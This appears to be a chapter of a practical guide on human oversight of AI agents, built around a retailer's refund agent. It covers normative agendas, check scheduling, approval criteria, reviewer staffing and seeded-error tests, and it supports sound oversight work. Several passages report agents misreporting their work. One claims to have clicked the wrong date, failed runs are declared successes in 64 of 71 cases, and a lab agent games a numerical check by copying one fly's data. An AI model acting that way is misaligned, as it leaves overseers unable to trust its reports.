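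It is hard to know how much detail to give an agent. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers debated how much of the scientific method to put in a prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose a method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. A detailed prompt supplied intermediate steps and helper code, but then the scientists had done much of the thinking themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt and cost more to run with the detailed one. The developers also could not always tell beforehand how much detail a task needed, and the agent's work could leave out things that seemed obvious to them.

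Steering also cannot show what the agent will do. Several of the developers judged finished work partly by the quality of the agent's plan because they assumed the agent had followed it.

### A normative agenda for the refund agent

Instructions cover only the kinds of cases that someone has thought of, so Baum and colleagues want people to also write down the purposes and values behind them, in what they call a normative agenda. The agenda states the rules, constraints and values that should govern the agent's work, and when the agent must hand over to a person. People set the agenda before the agent starts and revise it after inspecting what the agent did.

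Their reason is that individually defensible decisions can add up to an outcome nobody wanted. In their example, an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group declines meetings for good reasons, such as a scheduling conflict or a minor topic. Over a week, however, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about mentoring but never wrote that down. Someone who approved each refusal separately would have had no reason to object. The refund agent could cause a similar problem by refusing every claim without a photograph, if most of those claims came from older customers.

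An agenda usually has four kinds of content. A short one for the refund agent might read:

- **Purposes.** Settle refund requests under the returns policy within one working day. A correct decision matters more than a fast one.
- **Authorisation boundaries.** Read orders, delivery records, photographs and past refunds. Pay claims of up to €200. Never close an account or accuse a customer of fraud.
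- **Considerations.** Treat customers alike whatever their name, age or language. If a photograph is missing, ask for one before deciding. Give long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt on claims under €15.
- **Escalation triggers.** Pass the case to a person if the records contradict each other, if the policy does not cover the claim, or if the item or bank account appears in an earlier refund. Stop all payments and alert the operator if the total paid in an hour reaches twice the usual amount.

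The considerations guide the agent in cases that the rules leave open. Baum and colleagues treat them as reasons that other facts can outweigh. A long-standing customer deserves the benefit of the doubt on a €12 claim, but perhaps not on the sixth such claim in a month. Nobody can list all these exceptions in advance, so the agenda needs regular revision.

An agent may not follow its written agenda, so Baum and colleagues rely on the model's own responsiveness to it and on restrictions both inside and outside the agent's software. The payment system should enforce the €200 limit so that the agent cannot exceed it. Fair treatment depends much more on the model's judgement, and the retailer has to check for it across many decisions. The retailer must therefore be able to compare the agent's records with the agenda, and revisions must take effect before the next inspection. If a high-risk agent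 cannot meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues would postpone its use.

Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no experimental evidence that agendas improve results. They acknowledge that a documented agenda can create an illusion of control if inspections become routine and change nothing. Their account also assumes that one person supervises the agent, and they say it needs further work before it can cover an institution. At the retailer, the customer service, legal and fraud teams may disagree about what belongs in the agenda, and someone has to make the decision and be accountable for the result.

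### While the agent acts

Monitoring can reveal that a run is going wrong in time to stop it, if the fault affects something people are watching. One task in the biology laboratory was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. A researcher checked the analysis with a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they did not, the data were already wrong and there was no point in continuing.

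The same plot might not reveal a smaller error. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number the items in a list differently, with Python starting at zero and MATLAB at one. An agent that overlooks this when it moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

A chart of refunds paid per hour has similar strengths and weaknesses. It would show the operator if the agent suddenly began to pay every claim, but not if it made 20 errors spread evenly through the day, because those would be part of the normal level. Passi and Singh advise designers to display a few signals of the faults that matter rather than a scrolling log of everything the agent does.

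The developers in the Microsoft interviews rarely watched their agents work. They assigned small tasks, so a quick glance was often enough, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One developer found that the agent did not recover even when given the right information, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

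In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely they involved the person. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, these strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene successfully by as much.

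Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. Their comments suggest that they needed to recognise when a risky moment called for judgement, as well as have the right controls. The sample is small for comparing four strategies, but the result fits the evidence on approval prompts. A retailer that improves its agent's plans can expect fewer errors to reach the reviewer, but should not expect the reviewer to get better at catching the rest.

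### How often to check a long task

If a person checks only the final result of a long task, an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when, between the first step and the last, a check saves the most time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning, told the agent what to correct and waited while it redid the rest.

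The calculation uses five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent carries out a step correctly
- *confirm*, the time a person needs to judge whether the work so far is right
- *diagnose*, the time needed to inspect one step while looking for the error
- *correct*, the time needed to explain the mistake to the agent
- *redo*, the time the agent takes to repeat one step

If these are the same for every step, the expected time for a block of *n* steps and everything after it is:

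confirm + pⁿ × R + Σ pᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − p) × [m × diagnose + correct + (n − m + 1) × redo + Rₘ]

The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could occur. R is the expected remaining time if the whole block is correct, and Rₘ is the expected remaining time from the last correct step before the error. A program works backwards from the end of the task and finds, for each starting point, the next check that gives the lowest total. The correction time does not affect the choice, because someone has to correct each error no matter when they find it.

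Suppose that the retailer's agent also reconciles each month's refunds with the bank statement. The task has 20 steps, and each has an independent 3% chance of an error. A full run then has a 46% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰), and a block of five steps has a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵). If a person checks the work after every five steps, they have at most five steps to search for an error, and the agent has at most five to redo, instead of up to 20. The checks don't prevent errors, so 46% of runs will still contain at least one.

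Whether this saves time depends on how long a check takes. Suppose inspecting a step takes 5 seconds and redoing it takes 10. If each check takes 10 seconds, the formula gives an expected total for checking, searching and redoing of 74 seconds with a check every five steps and 108 seconds with a single check at the end. If each check takes 30 seconds, the totals are 166 and 141 seconds, so the single check is faster. The two schedules take the same time when a check takes about 21 seconds.

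Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Average completion time fell by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a check at the end to 229 with the schedule's intermediate checks. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors. Completion time fell by about 29% for these and about 2% for errors in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for late ones. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The checks were also 38% shorter on average, because participants had to consider only the most recent steps.

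The saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and at the accuracy rates used to schedule the checks, about two-thirds of runs would fail.

The formula also measures only time, so a wrong payment counts the same as a misspelt heading if the agent can redo both in ten seconds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include money and risk, and could make checks mandatory for high-stakes actions.

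Assuming that a person who checks the work always judges it correctly is a more serious problem for oversight. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. The agents' most frequent error in that study was misreporting what they had done. One agent reported clicking July 4th as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A useful check therefore has to show the result as well as the agent's description of it.

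### Which actions need approval

Like Singapore's framework, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends human confirmation for irreversible and unusual steps. It also recommends confirmation for ambiguous ones. An organisation should decide explicitly what oversight to apply to payments, deletions, permission changes and outgoing messages, though it need not be the same for each.

For the refund agent, four criteria cover most cases: whether the retailer can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, whether the action has a legal effect on someone, and whether a reviewer could see the fault. If the reviewer could not see the fault, an approval prompt records who approved the action but gives little protection. The retailer then has to show the reviewer the missing evidence or use another control.

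| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Harm if wrong | Legal effect | Can a reviewer see the fault? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a customer for a photograph | Yes, with an apology | Small | None | Yes | No approval |
| Refund €15 for a T-shirt | Rarely worth the effort | Small | Settles a small claim | Yes, with the case file | No approval; audit a sample |
| Refund €180 for an item with an earlier refund | Not easily, if it is fraud | Moderate | Settles a claim | Yes, if the earlier refund is on the screen | Approval before payment |
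| Refuse a €2,000 claim | Yes, by paying late | Large for the customer | Possibly significant under Article 22 of the GDPR | Usually, with the photograph and the policy | A subject-matter expert decides |
| Close an account on suspicion of fraud | Only partly | Large for the customer | Possibly significant under Article 22 of the GDPR | Not without an investigation | The agent has no access to this function |
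| Pay 400 refunds in one batch | Not easily | Large | Settles many claims | No, if the prompt shows only the total | Payment limit; separate checks on doubtful cases |

The criteria can conflict. The retailer can easily pay a refund late, but a customer who needs the €2,000 this month may not be able to wait, and some customers never challenge a refusal. The retailer should judge reversibility from the point of view of the person harmed.

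### After the agent has acted

An audit can examine the agent's method and compare many decisions at once, so it can reveal the pattern of refusals that people approving actions one at a time would miss. But the records can be very long. In an example from Passi and Singh, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with Magentic-UI that a clearer display can speed up this work without making people better at finding errors.

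An auditor cannot save time by relying on the agent's own report. *CURA* (2026), which presents an automated alarm for agents that operate computers, examined 71 failed runs on OSWorld, a set of test tasks. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 runs and did not declare failure in any of the 71. The paper found no evidence of deliberate deception. Passi and Singh similarly warn that a model's explanation of its reasoning can be coherent but wrong. The retailer's auditor should compare the agent's records with outside evidence, such as the bank's list of payments.

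The auditor's findings should change the agenda. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses 365 responses from people asked what they would do after an agent had failed. For the long term, they mainly proposed changing the agent's permissions, changing its instructions or checking its work by hand. They tended to propose new permissions when the failure concerned the agent's autonomy, and manual checks when it had misrepresented its work. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely than those who had experienced one to suggest changes such as new permissions.

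In the torn coat case, a lower payment limit would delay many honest customers, while an instruction to search by item would address the cause. The correction also needs checking. When the developers in the Microsoft interviews asked an agent to fix one fault, they had to review all the code again in case it had changed something else. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulations before using it. The retailer could run a revised agenda on last month's requests, including the one about the torn coat, with payments switched off.

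### An attention budget

The retailer has to divide limited attention among these tasks. Suppose one reviewer has seven hours a day for refunds, and payments wait until the review is finished. The reviewer can spend 25 seconds on each of the 1,000 refunds, or spend three minutes on each of 140 and let the rest go through unreviewed.

| | Quick review of all refunds | Careful review of selected refunds |
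|---|---|---|
| Refunds reviewed | 1,000 | 140 |
| Time for each | 25 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Errors among them | 20 | 10 (assumption) |
| Catch rate | 13.6% (assumption) | 60% (assumption) |
| Errors caught | about 3 | 6 |
| Correct decisions among them | 980 | 130 |
| False alarm rate that cancels the benefit | 0.3% | 4.6% |

On these assumptions, careful review of selected cases catches twice as many errors. The 13.6% is the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command, and refund reviewers may do better or worse. The 60% is the top of the range suggested earlier for reviewers with the case file and several minutes per decision. At the bottom of that range, 30%, careful review would also catch only three errors.

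The result depends most on how well the retailer selects the 140 cases. A random selection would contain 2.8 errors on average, and the reviewer would catch 1.7 of them, fewer than by looking quickly at every case. Careful review catches more errors than the quick look only if the selected cases contain at least five of the 20 errors.

The alarm in *CURA* gives some idea of whether catching half the errors is realistic. It detected 42.3% of failed runs, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. At those rates, it would flag about 73 refunds a day, including eight or nine errors. If the reviewer chose the other 67 cases at random, the 140 cases would contain about nine errors, close to the assumed ten. But the alarm was designed for long computer tasks and typically sounded 31 steps before the end. A refund takes far fewer steps, and a wrong decision can follow an ordinary sequence of actions.

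Several other changes would reverse the result:

- Quick review catches more errors if its catch rate exceeds 30%, which is possible when the fault is obvious on the screen.
- It also catches more if careful review finds fewer than 27% of the errors in the selected cases.
- Quick review may save more money if the costliest errors are among the 860 refunds that nobody would otherwise see.

False alarms are less of a problem with careful review, because the reviewer sees far fewer correct decisions. If both methods wrongly rejected 1% of correct decisions, quick review would add about ten errors a day and catch three, while careful review would add one and catch six. But at the 5.9% false alarm rate in Yan's study of everyday tasks, even careful review would add about eight errors, more than the six it would catch, so the retailer would be better off with no review.

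The escalation triggers in the agenda can select many of the 140 cases, but the reviewer must have time for the cases they select. If the triggers send the reviewer 300 refunds a day, each gets 84 seconds. The retailer would then have to narrow the triggers or pay for more hours.

Some of the 140 places should go to refunds chosen at random, because fraudsters may learn which claims avoid the triggers. If errors are spread evenly among the selected cases, giving up 20 of those places would reduce the number of errors caught by less than one a day. In a month of 20 working days, the reviewer would check 400 random refunds and catch about three of the roughly five errors in them. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but a much higher number would show that the triggers were missing more errors than expected.

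The operator also needs time to revise the agenda. Taking an hour a day from the reviewer for this would mean 20 fewer careful reviews and about one fewer caught error. If the hour led to an instruction that removed the cause of two wrong refunds a day, it would prevent more errors than the lost reviews would have caught, and the instruction would keep preventing them on days when nobody changed anything.

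## Assign operators and subject-matter experts

Reviewing 140 doubtful refunds a day takes someone who knows the returns policy and the usual frauds, but anyone who is watching and has permission can halt a runaway batch of payments. Few retailers can afford experts for both jobs, so they have to decide which faults an operator can handle, which need an expert, and how the two can reach each other before the money goes out.

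### What an overseer needs

The four conditions that the EDPS applies to human oversight come from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask when a person can do this reliably. In their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores what the reviewer decides.
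- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. The knowledge does not have to be complete.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

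On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), about people overseeing a drone, fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash.

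Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge an overseer needs. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its ranking.

An employer can weaken an overseer's good intentions without meaning to. For example, a human resources manager may have to both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in an AI system's ranking. If the manager can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict. Badly designed jobs can also lead people to override correct outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design, suggests that a motivating job makes appropriate intentions more likely but cannot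 rule out bad ones.

Passi and Singh's four components of oversight (knowledge, observation, control and intervention) overlap with these conditions. Knowing how an agent fails and observing what it is doing contribute to epistemic access. Control and intervention are forms of causal power. Control limits the agent's tools, data and permitted actions, while intervention pauses, redirects or reverses its work.

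These distinctions help with staffing because a person can have one component without the others. For example, a refunds specialist may know how the agent goes wrong but never see it at work, while an operator may see every step without knowing which one is a mistake.

The four components do not cover self-control or fitting intentions. Passi and Singh partly address this gap by advising deployers to give oversight its own time, training and staff instead of adding informal review to a full workload. Their list is more useful for judging what a product lets people see and do, while Sterz's also helps an employer choose people and design their jobs.

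Neither list settles how a team should divide the work. At the retailer, the operator may be able to stop a payment but need the specialist, who cannot stop it, to recognise the fraud. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but say their definition would need adapting to cover a group as a whole. The retailer's team can be effective only if the specialist's knowledge reaches the operator in time.

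### The fly that stood for a group

Passi and Singh's fruit fly case shows why watching an agent and checking its answer may not be enough. The laboratory was testing agents on ordinary research tasks, and one agent passed the numerical check with a result that was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". According to the lead researcher, the agent had picked a fly with a large amount of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's data to represent all the others.

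As a made-up example, suppose that the light makes five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second, an average of 6. An agent that took the shortcut of using one fly could report as little as 2 or as much as 10, depending on the fly. Even if it used the middle fly and reported the correct average, a scientist could not tell from that figure whether all five responded alike.

Ryo needed both to know the accepted method and to see the agent's steps. An operator with no training in biology could have read those steps without noticing anything strange, and a biologist who saw only the output file would have accepted it.

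An operator can recognise a fault when the system departs from normal operation or breaks a written limit. For example, the refund queue may stop moving, the agent may open staff payroll files, or it may try to pay €250 when its limit is €200. Spotting these faults takes little knowledge of refunds, and software can raise an alarm for most of them.

It takes a subject-matter expert to notice when an agent has used the wrong method but reached a plausible result. Suppose a coat's seam fails after four months and the agent refuses a refund because the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The agent has quoted the policy and counted the days correctly, so the operator sees an ordinary refusal. A refunds specialist knows that EU law gives buyers at least two years' protection against faulty goods, so the shop's returns period does not settle the claim.

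Judging unfinished work can also require an expert. Passi and Singh describe agents that complete about 80% of a task, leaving someone to judge whether the rest is routine tidying or a sign that the agent misunderstood the task. An operator can see that 50 refunds are still open, but may not know whether they are slow or the agent cannot handle that kind of claim.

One expert may not be enough. The one-frame labelling error that the same laboratory described arose because two programming languages number lists differently, which a specialist in insect behaviour might not know. Similarly, a fraud investigator may know little about consumer law. Expertise also doesn't remove automation bias, as the experiments with radiologists and teachers showed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when the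 work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

### Experts without authority

In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams at about 16 and 18. The case shows what can happen when knowledgeable people have no power over a system, although the algorithm was not an AI agent. The algorithm relied on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. It disproportionately affected disadvantaged students.

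Ofqual had expert advice available, but its External Advisory Group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. In May 2020 Ofqual's board decided to consult the exam boards, but not the public, on the final details, according to minutes reported by Tes, an education magazine. The government later abandoned the algorithm's results and let teachers' grades stand.

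Jo-Anne Baird, a member of an independent advisory group that worked on the model, told the New Statesman that Ofqual worked within a remit set by politicians. She called the priority given to preventing grade inflation "a political direction". Her account suggests that advisers could contribute to the statistics while having little say over the aim.

In Sterz's terms, the advisers had epistemic access without causal power. That alone does not mean they should have had a veto, because how much grade inflation to accept is partly a political question, and elected politicians have a better claim to decide it than statisticians. But advisers could have weaker powers, such as a right to publish objections or to receive a written answer before the system goes into use.

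The retailer can divide authority in a similar way. Its refunds specialist should not set the refunds budget, but should be able to hold a doubtful payment or refusal. If the specialist objects to the agent's method, the agent should stop deciding that type of claim until the manager has answered in writing. Otherwise the agent could go on wrongly refusing claims for the faulty coats for months after the specialist objected.

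### Whether supervision wears away skill

An expert may lose some expertise by supervising an agent instead of doing the work. Mitchell and colleagues, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", write that "oversight degrades the overseer". As a machine takes over more of a task, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they must step in. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

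Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even less careful. They do not show that this has happened.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a reason to expect people to adapt slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger answer to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because even a good display cannot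 shorten a reviewer's shift or supply missing expertise.

Their argument combines several problems that need different remedies. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but someone who has not decided a refund request for a year needs practice. Much of the evidence they cite also concerns people who use AI in their own work, so it only indirectly supports the claim about supervising agents.

#### The Polish colonoscopy study

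The most direct evidence of lost professional skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who checked patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

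In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the system was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction and in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to allow for doctors getting used to the system.

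Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

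This observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them besides the use of AI. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

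The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI arrived, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A heavier workload could explain the falls both with and without the AI. Loss of unaided skill explains the fall with the AI less easily, because the AI was there to help. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

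Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, interpret the Polish result as "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and auditing performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

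#### Later evidence

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used the AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

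The two studies do not directly contradict each other. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. Their result for experienced doctors is also too uncertain to rule out a modest decline.

Other research is mildly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a three-year study in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline, though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over that long anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and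 clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but nobody has measured it among people who supervise refund agents. To guard against it, the retailer could have its specialist decide five refunds each day before seeing the agent's decisions. At four minutes per refund, this would take 20 minutes. New staff can learn the work in the same way, so that the retailer doesn't depend on one person who remembers how to do it.

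### What expert time costs

Suppose that an operator costs the retailer €25 an hour and a refunds specialist €50. If specialists spent three minutes on each of the 1,000 daily refunds, they would need 50 hours, so the retailer would have to employ about seven of them, at a total cost of €2,500 a day. If they caught 60% of the agent's errors, they would stop 12 a day at about €208 each, not counting the cost of any correct decisions they wrongly rejected. It is worth paying €208 to stop a €2,000 fraud but not to correct a €15 refund.

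Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating expert attention as scarce and reserving it for decisions that need human judgement. For most refunds, the specialist can read a sample of the agent's records. The fly case suggests that the specialist should examine the method as well as the result.

Suppose the agent begins to settle small claims without opening the customer's photograph. This affects 300 of the 1,000 refunds it handles each day, but only six of them come out wrong. If a specialist checks only the results of ten random refunds, the sample has about a 6% chance of including a wrong decision (1 − 0.994¹⁰). If the specialist reads how the agent handled the same ten refunds, the chance that at least one record shows an unopened photograph is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even a specialist who noticed the omission in only half of the affected records would have an 80% chance of finding it that day.

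Sampling is much worse at catching rare faults. If a fault affects one refund in 1,000, a specialist who reads ten records a day for 20 working days has only an 18% chance of seeing an example.

Expert review of a sample of decisions is enough when an error repeats, each instance does little harm and the retailer can correct past decisions. The refused claim for a seam that failed after four months meets these conditions if the retailer then searches for similar refusals and pays those customers. The specialist should still decide each refusal of a €2,000 claim, because a single mistake can do serious harm.

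### A staffing plan for the refund agent

The plan below gives each person the information and powers their role requires. It also shows what Article 26's "competence, training and authority" could mean in practice at the retailer. The hours are planning assumptions.

| Role | Information | Time | Powers | Escalation route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Payment totals, alarms, written limits and case files | 7 hours a day: 6 for 120 selected refunds at 3 minutes each, 1 for alarms and revising the agent's instructions | Hold or decline any payment; halt all payments without asking | Specialist for doubtful claims; manager after any halt |
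| Refunds specialist | Case files, the agent's full records, the returns policy, consumer law and fraud reports | 2 hours a day: 12 referred claims at 5 minutes, 10 full records at 4 minutes, 5 unaided decisions at 4 minutes | Decide referred claims; stop the agent from handling a type of claim | Manager, who must answer a written objection within one working day |
| Manager | Daily list of halts, objections and known losses | 15 minutes a day; the manager or a deputy is reachable whenever the agent runs | Suspend the agent, cut off its access to the payment system and assign staff to take over | Directors for a long suspension or serious harm; developer contact for software faults |
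| Developer contact | Records of the fault, the software version and recent changes | Responds within one hour if the stop function fails, and within one working day otherwise | Correct the software or restore an earlier version, but not restart payments | The developer's engineers, with progress reports to the manager |

On these assumptions, the operator and specialist cost €275 a day, about a ninth of the cost of having specialists review everything. The manager's time and the developer's support would add to this.

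In this plan, the operator can halt payments without asking permission, but the manager should restart the agent only when the specialist agrees that the team has found the cause. A mistaken halt usually delays refunds briefly, while waiting for permission could let hundreds of wrong payments go out. For the same reason, Passi and Singh advise deployers to name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records and require it to repeat work.

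A manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds has a reason not to suspend the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving an AI system's output, and that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny. The retailer could make its finance director responsible for suspensions, or at least let the specialist take unanswered objections to the director. It should also accept some mistaken halts, because an operator punished for one will hesitate to halt the agent again.

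Six hours of case review is a long time for one person. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but do not say how long a shift should last. The retailer could have two clerks each review cases for three hours and help customers directly for the rest of the day. The clerks would still get some practice with ordinary refunds and might hear about new frauds before these appear in the agent's records.

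A smaller retailer may have only one person who can act as both operator and specialist. Combining the roles removes the delay between recognising a fault and stopping it, but leaves nobody to check that person's judgement. The manager can at least ask an outside specialist to read a sample of records each month.

With the full team, the agent would pass the second claim for the torn coat to the operator, because its instructions require it to pass on any item with an earlier refund. The operator would hold the €180 and send the case to the specialist. If the agent had missed the earlier refund and the operator found it in the case file, the specialist would also stop the agent from deciding coat claims and ask the developer contact to add a search by item. If the specialist were away and no deputy could decide, the operator would keep the payment on hold and tell the customer when to expect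 an answer.

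## Test whether the oversight works

The staffing plan gives the operator case files, three minutes for each refund and the power to halt payments, but the operator may still miss wrong refunds. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally supervises a system but lacks the practical capacity to judge it independently. It proposes explicit tests of reviewers' power. The most direct test is to hide known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewers reject.

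*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites two US precedents. Airport security officials project pictures of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but withholds, alongside real patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review alerts from AI monitors inside AI companies, although their employer, Apollo Research, has tested two of the monitors.

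### A test plan with a pass mark

The retailer should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that an organisation could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends writing down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

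The agent's error rate determines the minimum pass mark. If the agent makes 20 wrong decisions and 980 correct ones a day, review reduces the number of errors only if the catch rate is more than 49 times the false alarm rate. The retailer could add a stricter mark for costly mistakes, such as catching 90% of wrong payments above €1,000.

The test's scope also depends on where the seeded errors enter the process. If the test team puts them straight into the operator's queue, the test covers only the operator. If the team puts them among the agent's decisions before the escalation triggers select cases, the test covers the whole arrangement, which Pistillo and colleagues call end-to-end detection. Suppose the triggers select half of the errors and the operator catches 75% of those. The arrangement then stops only 37.5% of errors, although a test of the operator alone would give 75%.

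### Choosing realistic errors

The best source of seeded errors is the agent's own past mistakes, which the retailer can collect from audits, complaints and bank records. The test should include each important type of error, because reviewers may catch nearly all wrong amounts but few misapplied policies.

Errors invented for a test are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each, to see whether AI systems would find them. The first errors were so basic that the systems quickly found them all. Harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reader would have to notice what was missing. For the refund agent, the test team could leave the earlier refund for the torn coat out of the agent's summary but keep it in the case file.

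A refunds specialist who doesn't know the intended answer should try each case first. If the specialist can't find the error with the information on the reviewer's screen, the retailer needs to improve the screen before it tests anyone.

The answer key may also be wrong. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center hid test cases among evidence from the city's police. In one case, the staff preparing a cocaine sample accidentally contaminated it with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, but the key listed only cocaine.

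### Hiding the errors among real cases

*Blind testing in firearms* explains that people may work differently when they know a case is a test, which can inflate their accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden samples than on declared ones.

In Houston, a quality team separate from the laboratory prepared test cases disguised as real ones, with invented names, plausible addresses and case numbers from the police system. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases and identified 51 as tests. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, or that several cases had consecutive numbers. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection.

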